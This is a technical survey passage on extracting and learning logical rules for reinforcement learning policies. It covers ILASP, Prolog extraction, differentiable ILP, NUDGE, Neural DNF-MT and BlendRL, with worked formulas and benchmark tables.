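Trained agents sometimes learn the right behaviour in one situation but not in its rotated or mirrored versions. To find such gaps, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, mined propositional rules from agents trained on Pac-Man and on simulated driving. They then used known symmetries to generalise each rule. For example, they extended "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way" to the other three directions. Finally, they forced the agent to obey the generalised rules. If its reward rose significantly, the agent had such a gap.

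On the six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the generalised sets of rules exposed a weakness of this kind, while random interference with the agent's moves did so at most 2% of the time. On the largest level with power capsules, enforcing a selection of the rules raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long didn't raise it. Results for driving were less clear, as randomly generated rules exposed more weaknesses than those based on symmetry in three of the five tasks.

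A rule with variables is therefore a prediction about situations outside the recordings, and the explainer has to test it on the agent.

### Relational reinforcement learning

Researchers first used rules of this kind to build agents rather than to explain them. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens with introducing *relational reinforcement learning* in 2001. This approach represents the environment as objects and relations, and policies as first-order rules. According to *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), the classic algorithms build a policy by gradually adding rules that improve it.

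The standard test was the blocks world, in which an agent moves blocks between stacks. A policy written for numbered positions would have to change each time a block was added. Džeroski and colleagues used three goals: building a single tower, putting every block on the ground, and placing one particular block on another. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Džeroski's group learned a separate policy for each goal and reported some generalisation across problems with 3 to 10 blocks.

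These methods depended on well-chosen predicates. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* points out that most of the methods were given helpful predicates in advance, such as one that counts the blocks.

Many rule-based policies are ordered lists, like those that BASIL evolves. *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) gives an example where the goal is to clear everything off the red blocks. The first rule makes the agent put down any block it is holding, so the later rules don't have to include a check that its hand is empty. Ordering also makes exceptions simple to handle, since a specific rule can come before the general rule it overrides.

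### When several actions are equally good

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) labels each state with the set of actions that are at least 90% as probable as the agent's most probable action. This avoids the mistake of treating a move as a negative example when it was just as good as the one the agent made.

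They adapted CN2, a learner of propositional rules that keeps several promising candidates at each step of the search. It scores a candidate by how many examples the rule covers and by how much more accurate it is on them than on the data as a whole. The set-valued version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat E}{E}\left(\frac{\hat P}{\hat E} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of examples and $P$ is the number of those examples whose set contains the rule's action. $\hat E$ and $\hat P$ are the same counts among the examples that meet the rule's conditions.

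The benefit is easiest to see on a grid of 20 by 20 cells where the agent must reach the top right corner. In most cells, up and right are equally good. Leaving aside a muddy patch near the centre, going right is optimal in all 380 cells outside the last column. If a coin flip decides each tie before learning starts, the rule "go right outside the last column" matches only about 200 of the 380 labels, and ordinary CN2 adds further rules that fit the coin flips. The set-valued version needed only two rules, one for going right until the last column and one for then going up.

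These two rules lead the agent straight through the mud. The mud covers few cells, so ignoring it lowers accuracy only slightly, but entering a muddy cell carries ten times the penalty of an ordinary step. Coppens and colleagues therefore added a second phase. They run the agent, note each state where the rules would choose differently, and add that state to the training data of the rule responsible. They then search again, starting from that rule. In the grid, this split the rule for going right into six, and an agent following the new rules walked around the mud.

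The larger test was a level of Super Mario in which the agent collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. The agent sees a grid of 10 by 10 cells around Mario, each with one of 24 possible contents. From 50 recorded episodes, the first phase produced ten rules. Seven make Mario jump and three make him go right, for example when one cell contains a brick and another contains a red coin. Jumping is usually the best action, but Mario has to go right to finish the level, so an agent that follows these ten rules gets little reward.

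After refinement, the rules scored about as well as the original agent over 50 episodes, but they were harder to read. The only refined rule printed in the paper has seven conditions, each requiring something to be absent from a cell. Coppens and colleagues suggest showing readers the ten general rules first, with the refinements listed underneath. This is sensible as long as readers know that the general rules alone aren't enough to play the game.

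Set-valued labels have another drawback for explanation. The rules describe actions that the agent rates as good enough, which may differ from the actions it takes. The two rules for the grid describe one good route, but the agent may take another or vary its route at random.

### Answer set programs from an agent's traces

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* again uses rules with variables, written as *answer set programs*. Such a program consists of facts and rules, and anything that does not follow from them counts as false. A solver computes its *answer sets*, the smallest sets of atoms consistent with the whole program. For cell 3 of the corridor with the key, the answer set contains the facts about the state and one derived action, move(right).

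Each recorded decision becomes an example with three parts: the facts that hold in the state, the action that must appear in an answer set, and the other actions, which must not appear in it. The learner, ILASP, then searches for the shortest set of rules that satisfies the examples.

Read strictly, this leaves no room for noise. If the agent explores and makes different moves in two identical states, no rules of this simple kind can satisfy both examples. An earlier work, *Towards neurosymbolic RL via inductive learning of answer set programs*, deals with this by giving each example a penalty and minimising

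$$\text{number of atoms in the rules} + \text{total penalty of the examples they get wrong}$$

An exception gets its own rule only if the penalties the rule avoids are greater than the number of atoms it adds. Examples from higher-reward episodes had higher penalties, so the rules are biased toward the agent's better play.

That work tested the method on Pac-Man. The language bias allowed only 226 possible rules, and the search took less than two seconds for each batch of training episodes. The three rules it found covered 84% of the examples. The first rule allows Pac-Man to move in a direction if food lies within four cells, no wall is in the way and any ghost is at least four cells away. Several directions can meet these conditions at once, so the rules can permit more than one action.

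### Four measures for a set of rules

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* proposes four measures for rules learned in this way. The *activation rate* of an action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules derive } a}{\text{steps where the agent takes } a}$$

The activation rate measures how much of the agent's use of an action the rules account for. It is not reduced when rules derive an action and the agent does something else. In the corridor, two rules without conditions, one for going left and one for going right, would both have an activation rate of 100%, although they explain nothing.

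A predicate's *feature coverage* is the share of all conditions in the rule bodies that use it. The corridor's two rules have four conditions in total. Two use `holding` and two use `toward`, so each predicate has 50% coverage.

The other two measures compare two sets of rules, $H_1$ and $H_2$. *Syntactic distance* compares their wording. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the sets of rule bodies for the same action, it is

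$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

*Semantic distance* compares what the rules derive in the same state. With $A_1(s)$ and $A_2(s)$ as the answer sets in state $s$, it is

$$\delta(s) = 1 - \frac{|A_1(s) \cap A_2(s)|}{|A_1(s) \cup A_2(s)|}$$

averaged over a set of states. Take the corridor's two rules and the tree written as rules, "right with the key, left without it". They have no body in common, so their syntactic distance is 1. If we count only the derived actions, their semantic distance is 0 in the original corridor and 1 in the mirrored one, where they choose opposite directions in every state. A semantic distance therefore depends on the states used to measure it.

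### What the measures showed

In the single-agent test, a simulated car crossed a road junction among up to 14 other vehicles by speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. According to the final rules, the car chooses its speed mainly by its distance from crossing vehicles, and it accelerates only when none is in the way. Activation rates were high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping speed. This is plausible, since a car may keep its speed when crawling toward the junction or when driving fast across it, and one short rule can't cover both. Predicates for vehicles in the same lane or directly in front hardly appeared in the rules.

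In the first multi-agent test, two agents carried requested shelves to delivery points in a warehouse. The activation rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules left most of the agents' moves unexplained. The increase came mainly from loading shelves, while the rates for moving and turning stayed roughly constant. The researchers attribute these flat rates to the many interchangeable ways of getting around, such as three left turns in place of one right turn. The vocabulary may also be a cause. It has predicates for the direction of shelves, delivery points and the other agent, but none for the way an agent is facing. Unless the directions are relative to the agent's heading, no rule can depend on where a step forward will lead.

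Some of the warehouse rules make obvious sense, such as turning right when carrying a requested shelf with a delivery point to the east. Others are easy to read but hard to make sense of, such as going forward when carrying a requested shelf if another requested shelf is at least three cells to the east.

The second multi-agent test had two defenders and an adversary. One of two landmarks was the goal, and only the defenders knew which. They tried to stay near it and keep the adversary away. The semantic distance between the two defenders' rules was almost as large as that between a defender's rules and the adversary's, although both defenders had the same task. The researchers suggest that each defender had learned to cover a different landmark. In the warehouse, by contrast, the semantic distance between the two agents fell during training for every action except turning right, while the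 syntactic distance hardly changed.

In both multi-agent tests, these distances kept changing after the return had levelled off, which suggests that the agents' policies were still changing too. But the distances only measure differences between sets of rules. With activation rates as low as those in the warehouse, they may reflect differences that the agents themselves don't have, and miss differences in moves that neither set of rules covers.

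Feature coverage has a related weakness, because a predicate in a rule that never applies counts as much as one in a rule that applies all the time. So the researchers also scrambled each predicate's values, for example by changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and measured how far the activation rate fell. In the warehouse, what the agent was carrying and where the requested shelves stood mattered most. The other agent's position mattered least, so the vocabulary could probably omit it.

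When the warehouse rules were applied to recordings from larger or harder warehouses, activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger ones, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. Rules for a narrow, well-defined action seem to carry over better than rules for general movement.

### Turning an agent into a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turns a trained agent into an ordered list of first-order rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A computer can run the result directly as a policy. The method has three stages:

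1. *Extraction* queries the agent for its preferred action in every state that it could reach. If there are too many states to list, DAgger collects them instead.
2. *Induction* builds the list one rule at a time, as FOIL does. It scores a rule by its coverage and precision, giving more weight to states that the agent visits often. A default action closes the list.
3. *Expansion* tries adding, reordering or deleting rules, and keeps a change only if it raises the return by at least a set margin.

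The main test is a larger version of the corridor, with two rooms, a key, a locked door and 16,944 reachable states. The best possible return is 0.812. For 15 fully trained agents, induction alone produced programs of six rules that achieved this return, more than the agents did. For 15 agents whose training had stopped early, the programs averaged 0.603 after induction. After expansion, 14 of these programs reached 0.812 and the other reached 0.811.

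As with pruning based on return, improving the program did not make it describe the agent better. For the agents with shortened training, the programs' actions differed from the agent's preferred action in 29% of states before expansion and 32% afterwards, with states weighted by how often the agent visits them. Garrido-Merchán describes the final program as repaired rather than as a faithful clone.

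The programs can also reveal faults in a way that networks can't. In three of the poorer programs, the rule for walking to the key didn't apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. Garrido-Merchán gave these programs to the language model Claude, which found the fault and wrote four changes. All four passed the test for a higher return, and all three programs reached the optimum. The random search in the expansion stage had needed 57 to 98 evaluations to bring each program to the optimum.

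### What the guarantees cover

Garrido-Merchán first proves a limit on how much return a program can lose compared with the agent's preferred actions. If the two disagree in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the agent visits, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. In the two-room task, $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.99, and the fully trained agents had an $\epsilon$ of about 0.05. The limit is therefore about 990, although no policy can earn even 1.

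The limit is so loose because it prices every disagreement at the worst conceivable cost. As with VIPER's losses, adding up the actual costs gives the exact difference in return:

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{program}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, A(s)$$

$J$ is the return, $D$ is the set of states where the agent and the program disagree, and $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$. $A(s)$ is how much the program would gain by taking the agent's action once in $s$ and then following its own rules again. Replacing each $A(s)$ with its absolute value gives a limit on the difference in return in either direction. For the fully trained agents, this limit was 0.073, typically about 13,700 times tighter than the first limit and equal to the true difference, which was in the program's favour.

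The second limit is much less useful than this comparison suggests. Calculating $A(s)$ requires a complete model of the task and the program's value in every state, and anyone who has both can calculate the two returns and subtract them. In practice, the formula is useful for showing which disagreements lower the return.

Expansion is guaranteed to stop, because every accepted change raises the return by at least the margin and the return has a maximum. It stops when no single change would raise the return by that much, though a better program that differs in several rules may still exist.

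### Relational features and grid size

Garrido-Merchán then tested whether rules carry over to new layouts. The agents learned a similar key-and-door task on an 8-by-8 grid, and explanations derived from that grid alone then controlled the agent on a smaller and a larger grid. Some of the trees used the same relational features as the Prolog rules, such as the direction of the shortest path to the key, while others used only coordinates.

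| Policy | Median size | Return, 6 × 6 | Return, 8 × 8 | Return, 16 × 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural agent | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART, relational features | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relational features | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

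As in the mirrored corridor, the policies that refer to objects still work after the change, while those that refer to positions fail completely. But trees given the same features do as well as logical rules. They also match the agent more closely, with about 99% fidelity on the original grid, compared with 91% for the rules.

Much of the programs' skill comes from the features their rules use. The first rule in one program makes the agent follow the path to the goal if there is one. A hand-written procedure finds that path by searching the grid for the shortest route around walls and locked doors. The rule is easy to read because it leaves finding the route to this procedure, and nothing in the program shows how the network finds its way. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that the method can't invent predicates missing from its vocabulary.

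Greedy induction also leaves redundant rules. In the same program, one rule makes the agent open the door if it is facing the door and carrying the key. The next makes it open the door whenever it is facing it, so the first rule has no effect. The redundant rule could mislead a reader into thinking that the agent checks for the key.

### Tasks without objects

On control tasks such as cart-pole, the state is a short list of physical quantities, so there are no objects for a variable to stand for. The rules become propositional, with conditions that compare one quantity with a threshold, and their advantage over trees disappears. Garrido-Merchán divided each quantity into between 2 and 12 ranges and compared the resulting rule lists with other readable policies, averaging over these settings:

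| Comparison | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule list minus CART tree | −78.5 | −15.0 |
| Rule list minus VIPER tree | −76.2 | −14.0 |
| Rule list minus a rule set in the style of Coppens and colleagues | +59.0 | +62.6 |

On cart-pole, where the agents scored about 490, the rule list lost to both trees for all 15 agents. (Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a certain height.)

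The lists also need many rules to score well. With two ranges per quantity, the cart-pole list has about nine rules and matches the agent's action in about 90% of states, but it scores only about 210. With 12 ranges, it scores 480 but has about 120 rules. On lunar lander, which has eight quantities, even a list of about 300 rules scores only 155, compared with the agent's 221.

Garrido-Merchán proves that the best possible list can match the network as closely as desired if the ranges are fine enough. But if the boundary between two actions runs diagonally through $d$ quantities, the number of cells along it grows in proportion to $B^{d-1}$, where $B$ is the number of ranges per quantity. With ten ranges per quantity, there are on the order of a thousand cells along the boundary for four quantities and ten million for eight.

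The explanation given for the rule list's lower accuracy than the trees is that an ordered list cannot share tests between rules as a tree shares them between branches. This can make a list longer but not less accurate, because a list with one rule per leaf can reproduce any tree. The lower accuracy may be due more to the induction stage, which picks rules greedily and allows at most three conditions in each. Other methods replace this greedy search by training weighted rules with gradient descent.

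## Training a policy made of weighted rules

Gradient descent trains a model by slightly adjusting each of its numbers in the direction that improves performance. It can't adjust an ordinary rule this way, because the rule is either in the program or not, and each of its conditions is either true or false. Differentiable inference replaces both of these yes-or-no values with numbers between 0 and 1.

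### One step of differentiable inference

Every atom gets a truth value between 0 and 1. This value may be an object detector's confidence or the output of a smooth formula, such as one that gradually raises the value of "the enemy is close" as the distance shrinks. Every candidate rule gets a weight.

Suppose the learner has two candidate rules for going right in the corridor. The first requires holding(key) and has a weight of 0.8. The second requires the opposite and has a weight of 0.2. If a detector is 90% sure that the agent has the key, the two conditions are true to degree 0.9 and 0.1, and the value of "right" is

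$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A rule with several conditions multiplies their truth values. If the first rule also required a door to the right, and this were true to degree 0.5, its body would be worth 0.45 instead of 0.9. When a variable could stand for several objects, such as any of three enemies, the system takes a soft maximum over them:

$$\text{softor}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_i e^{x_i/\gamma}$$

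When $\gamma$ (here a smoothing parameter, not the discount factor) is small, this is almost the largest value, but it changes smoothly with every input. The system then repeats the whole step, so conclusions from one round can serve as conditions in the next.

A function called a *softmax* turns unrestricted numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. In the example, these numbers could be 1.39 and 0. If going right earned more reward than expected, training would raise the first number. If it rose to 2.39, the weights would be 0.92 and 0.08, and the value of "right" would be 0.83. The learner can therefore move from one rule to another in small steps, which a search over whole rules can't do.

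Some systems combine rules using the weighted sum above, while others take the soft maximum of the weighted values, which is about 0.72 in this example.

### From labelled examples to rewards

In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced differentiable ILP, a system that uses this kind of inference to learn rules from examples. According to *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, the system generates candidate rules from templates, gives a weight to each combination of candidates, and adjusts the weights until the derived atoms match the labels. It tolerates noise because a wrong label shifts the weights only slightly.

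Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo brought the method to reinforcement learning in 2019. They attached weights to single rules instead of combinations of rules, which saves memory, and trained the weights on reward instead of labels. Their agent also invents helper predicates. In a blocks world with four blocks, it learned five chained rules for building a single tower. Following these rules, the agent moves a free block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. The rules don't select a move when every block is on the floor, so the agent starts with random moves.

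Each rule in the chain has a weight between 0.90 and 0.97. Multiplying them along the chain gives a move that satisfies every condition a value of only about 0.72. The agent spreads the remaining 0.28 evenly over all 25 possible moves, most of which do nothing and incur a small penalty. This helps explain why the rules' return is slightly below the best possible.

The comparison was with a small neural network, which learned each training task almost perfectly:

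| Task | Rules | Network | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a tower, 4 blocks | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Build a tower, 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Spread the blocks out, 4 blocks | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Spread the blocks out, 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Walk around a cliff, 5 × 5 grid | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Walk around a cliff, 7 × 7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |

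Both agents trained only on the smaller version of each task. The network received positions, while the rules used relations such as on(X, Y), so some of the difference may come from the input features. Garrido-Merchán's trees showed the same effect when they used coordinates.

The network did better than the rules in one comparison, on a version of the cliff task where wind sometimes blows the agent downward. It did better from all three new starting cells on the original grid, presumably because the wind had made the agent visit more cells during training. The network failed again on larger grids.

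### NUDGE

Templates produce too many candidates once a game has more than a few kinds of objects. In 2023, Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, used a trained neural agent to choose the candidates. Their method, NUDGE, works as follows:

1. Start with a very general rule for each action.
2. Extend each rule by one condition, in many different ways.
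3. Score each new rule by how closely the actions it suggests match the neural agent's action probabilities in recorded states. The score corrects for how often the rule's conditions hold, since very general rules would otherwise come out ahead.
4. Keep the best few and extend them again.
5. Give the surviving rules random weights and train these on reward, with a neural critic to estimate values.

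The neural agent only helps choose the candidates. Step 5 trains the weights on reward, so the finished rules are a new agent, and the method does not ensure that they behave like the neural one.

NUDGE's main tests were three small games. In GetOut, the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and dodges a bigger one, and in Loot it matches keys to chests. With the narrowest search, NUDGE used 5, 6 and 8 rules for these games. An unguided version used 5, 30 and 40 and performed worse in all three.

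The researchers then changed the games without retraining the agents. In a larger GetOut with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.6 and the neural agent −20.9, close to the −22.5 of random play. When the chests in Loot changed colour, NUDGE scored 5.6 and the neural agent 0.8. For a version of 3Fishes where colour decides which fish is dangerous, the researchers first replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in NUDGE's rules by hand. NUDGE then scored 3.6 and the neural agent −0.4. This result shows how easily a person can edit the rules, but not that the agent adapts.

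NUDGE's results on Atari games are harder to draw conclusions from. An expert supplied the candidate rules, so the results don't test the guided search. In Asterix, NUDGE scored 6,259 against 124.5 for DQN, a standard neural method that learns action values. But random play scored 235, so DQN was too weak a baseline for the comparison to show much. In Freeway, DQN was slightly ahead, at 25.8 to 21.4.

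### What a weight tells the reader

These are some of NUDGE's rules for GetOut, in words:

| Weight | Action | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.57 | Jump | An enemy is close |
| 0.29 | Go right | No key, and the key is to the right |
| 0.56 | Go right | Has the key, and the door is to the right |

The rule for walking toward the key has no competitor when the enemy is far away, so the agent can follow it often despite its low weight of 0.29. The weights matter when two rules apply at once. Suppose the condition that an enemy is close is true to degree 0.6, and all other conditions are fully true. Jumping then has a value of 0.34, which is more than the 0.29 for walking to the key but less than the 0.56 for walking to the door. A reader can therefore tell from the weights, but not from the conditions alone, that an enemy at this distance is more likely to make the agent jump on its way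 to the key than on its way to the door.

Delfosse and colleagues measured how much depends on the weights by setting them all to 1:

| Game | NUDGE | All weights 1 | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GetOut | 17.86 | 11.59 | −22.5 |
| 3Fishes | 0.05 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Loot | 5.66 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

In Loot, the same rules without their weights perform no better than random play, so a reader who ignores the weights will misunderstand the policy.

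Weights can also mislead when they are high. The cliff-walking agent in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* has a rule for going left with a weight of 0.653, but the rule requires a number to be its own successor, so it never applies. This is how the agent learned not to go left. Its two rules for going down have weights of 0.561 and 0.411, but both mean "at the right edge", one directly and the other through an invented predicate, so they amount to one rule with almost full weight.

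Jiang and Luo designed their system to push weights toward 1. Any value the rules leave unassigned goes to random moves, so an agent acts reliably only if the relevant weights are high. When they instead rescaled the values to add up to 1, an action only had to score higher than the others, so the weights were no longer pushed toward 1, and the resulting policies were hard to interpret.

### Rounding to true or false, and back

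If soft weights are hard to read, one can round them after training. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, built a network for this purpose. Its first layer consists of "and" nodes and its second of "or" nodes, with one "or" node for each action. Truth values run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

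where $\delta$ is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". Take an "and" node with two inputs and weights of 6, so that $\beta = 6 - 12 = -6$. If both inputs are true, the sum is $12 - 6 = 6$, and tanh turns this into almost exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1. For an "or" node, $\beta$ is 6, and one true input is enough. A negative weight means "not". Training starts with $\delta$ close to 0 and increases its size gradually, since a network with strict logic from the outset may learn no rules at all.

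After training, a procedure removes connections that make little or no difference and rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. Every node can then be written as a logical rule, and these rules form an answer set program. This program always gives the same output as the rounded network, and the translation works in both directions.

Baugh and colleagues used this to edit an agent that had learned to go through three doors in a corridor and step onto a goal. They changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door, either from the cell in front of it or while standing on it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both versions. A person rewrote a few of the logical agent's rules and translated them back into network weights, and the edited agent finished both versions in the fewest possible steps without retraining. These edits change the network that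 acts, unlike the edits to INTERPRETER's programs.

The risk lies in the rounding. In one run on the corridor task, the node for the third action had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In a certain state, the inputs were −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. With $\beta = 2.05$, the sum is

$$1.29(-0.51) + 0.76(0.92) + 4.33(-0.78) + 2.05 \approx -1.29$$

so the output is −0.86, and the agent does not take the action. Rounding turns the inputs into −1, 1 and −1 and all three weights into 6. Now $\beta$ is 12, the sum is $-6 + 6 - 6 + 12 = 6$, and the action becomes true. The least important input now counts as much as the most important one. Since another action was already true in that state, the program recommended two actions at once.

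This was the only such failure among the 26 runs that had learned the task, and the other 25 gave programs that took the shortest route. Another six runs hadn't learned the task. Extracting rules lowered performance more on harder tasks. For blackjack, the researchers rounded only the "and" layer and kept the action probabilities, using ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilities. They compared the results with the best policy found by a standard method. The trained networks' preferred action differed from that policy's in 21% of states. With the extracted rules, this rose to 28%, and the share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi game with 300 possible starts, the rounded networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of them.

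As with fitted trees, a proof about the rounded rules applies only to the rounded agent.

### Sharing decisions with a network

Rules are poor at fast reactions, such as lining up a shot. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore let rules and a neural network act together. The probability of each action is a mixture:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

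Here $\beta$ is the network's share of the decision, and it varies by state. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training on reward set their weights. A second set of rules can determine $\beta$. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey, these rules give more weight to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close and to the logic when nothing is around. Shindo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the kangaroo can punch, so the network had to learn this on its own.

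They compared the result with NUDGE, DQN and PPO, a standard method that trains a neural policy directly. On this scale, 0 is random play and 100 is a human player:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| DQN | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| NUDGE | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

NUDGE did acceptably in Kangaroo, which has few enemies, and failed in the two games that need quick reactions. When the researchers removed the enemies or barrels, PPO scored nothing in any of the three games. BlendRL still collected some reward because its rules led it to the ladders and divers.

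The price is that the rules explain only part of each decision. Suppose that in some cell of the corridor the rules give "right" a probability of 0.9, the network gives it 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.6. The mixture gives

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

so the agent usually goes left, although its rules clearly favour right. The formula does limit the damage. The network can shift at most a share $\beta$ of the probability away from what the rules give, so a reader who knows that $\beta$ is 0.05 can rely on the rules almost completely.

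In BlendRL, $\beta$ is high exactly when the agent is in danger. The readable rules therefore cover tasks such as finding the way to a ladder, but not the moments when one wrong move can lose a life, which the network covers. For those moments, BlendRL provides importance maps over the image, which have the weaknesses of other saliency maps. The balance also shifts during training. In Seaquest, the agent relied mostly on its rules at first, then relied more on the network as it reached stages with more enemies.

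Training includes a bonus for using both parts, which is largest when $\beta$ is one half. A $\beta$ near one half may therefore reflect the bonus as much as any need for both parts.

### Rules that only teach

A more recent approach uses rules during training and then discards them. In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) start with *options*, small policies for subtasks such as climbing or jumping over a barrel. They train each option in a modified game with its own reward. Weighted rules then choose among the options, for example by picking "climb" when nothing is around. A neural policy trains alongside the rules and shares the decisions with them, as in BlendRL. Finally, the researchers remove the rules and options and keep training the neural policy alone.

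These are game scores, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the BlendRL table:

| Agent | Seaquest | Kangaroo | Donkey Kong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,247 | 14,592 | 4,536 |
| NUDGE | 63 | 404 | 21 |
| BlendRL | 117 | 1,482 | 85 |
| Rules and options only | 1,186 | 1,701 | 860 |
| Rules, options and network | 2,812 | 5,148 | 33,690 |
| Network alone, after further training | 4,759 | 131,842 | 216,793 |

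BlendRL and PPO rank in the opposite order from the 2024 experiments, so BlendRL's advantage seems to depend on how the agents are trained. PPO's score in Kangaroo is also misleading, because the agent stood in a corner punching monkeys and never reached the second floor. Giving PPO the object positions as extra input didn't fix this, but the agent with rules, options and a network reached the third floor in 60% of runs.

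The best agent in the table contains no rules. The rules describe part of its training, and someone would have to test the agent itself to find out whether they still explain why it climbs.

Two related methods need only a few incomplete rules. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses three rules that an earlier system learned on a 5 × 5 grid with one key and one door to train DQN agents on larger grids with more keys. When the agent explores, each action that the rules suggest gets a weight of 0.8 and every other action gets 0.2. With five actions and one suggestion, the agent picks the suggested action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent doesn't explore, it multiplies each action's value by $1 + \epsilon w$, where $w$ is the action's weight and $\epsilon$ is the current exploration rate.

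On 8 × 8 grids with two or four keys, this more than doubled DQN's return. The reasoning added 1–5% to training time. Trusting the rules too little or too much made the results worse, which makes sense for rules that came from an easier task. In the key-and-door experiments, $\epsilon$ never fell below 0.3. At that level, the factors are 1.24 and 1.06, so even at the end of training the agent prefers a suggested action if its estimated value is at least 86% of the best alternative's.

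*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) does the same for PPO in two ways. The first raises the probability of suggested actions while the agent gathers experience. If the network gives such an action a probability of 0.10, the strongest setting raises it to 0.18. The second leaves these probabilities unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that rewards agreement with the rules. Raising the probabilities worked better when the agent had trouble finding any reward. On a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, it was the only method that came close to the best return. Changing the objective gave the highest final returns in the harder office-delivery and room-patrol tasks, but it sometimes did worse than plain PPO in a game of touching coloured balls in order.

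In the main experiments, both kinds of guidance fade to zero, so the finished agent is an ordinary network, and the rules may explain little of its behaviour. In the ball game, for example, the rules cover only touching red before green, while the harder versions also require touching blue before cyan and magenta before yellow. Whatever the agent learned about those other colours is stored only in its network.

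## Where the features in the rules come from

In all the rules so far, someone supplied the predicates or a way to compute them. If we remove holding(key) from the corridor's vocabulary, rules can mention only the agent's cell. No set of such rules can reproduce the agent's behavior, because the agent goes left on its first visit to cell 2 and right on its second. The position-only tree failed for the same reason.

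A learner can solve this by *predicate invention*, which means defining a predicate that the background knowledge did not contain. The corridor needs one that records whether the agent has been in cell 0:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{inv}(T) &\leftarrow \text{at}(0, T) \\ \text{inv}(T) &\leftarrow \text{next}(S, T),\ \text{inv}(S) \end{aligned}$$

$S$ and $T$ are time steps, and next(S, T) means that $T$ comes directly after $S$. The first rule makes inv true when the agent is in cell 0, and the second keeps it true from then on. The agent's policy is then "right if inv, left otherwise". Together, the rules and the policy are the two-state Moore machine for the corridor, rewritten as logic.

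The new predicate could be called either "holds the key" or "has been in cell 0", because both are true at exactly the same steps in the recordings.

### From pixels to predicates

For an agent that plays from a screen, even a simple predicate such as "the ball is above the paddle" depends on several earlier steps. A detector turns pixels into objects with positions. Functions turn those positions into relations, such as distance and speed. A threshold or a smooth curve then turns each relation into a truth value.

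*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds most of this chain into the agent. Its agents, called SCoBots, can use only quantities that people have names for. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, and current and previous positions. The second uses human-written functions to compute relations between the objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a rule-extraction method then converts the network into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as, or better than, networks that play from the screen image.

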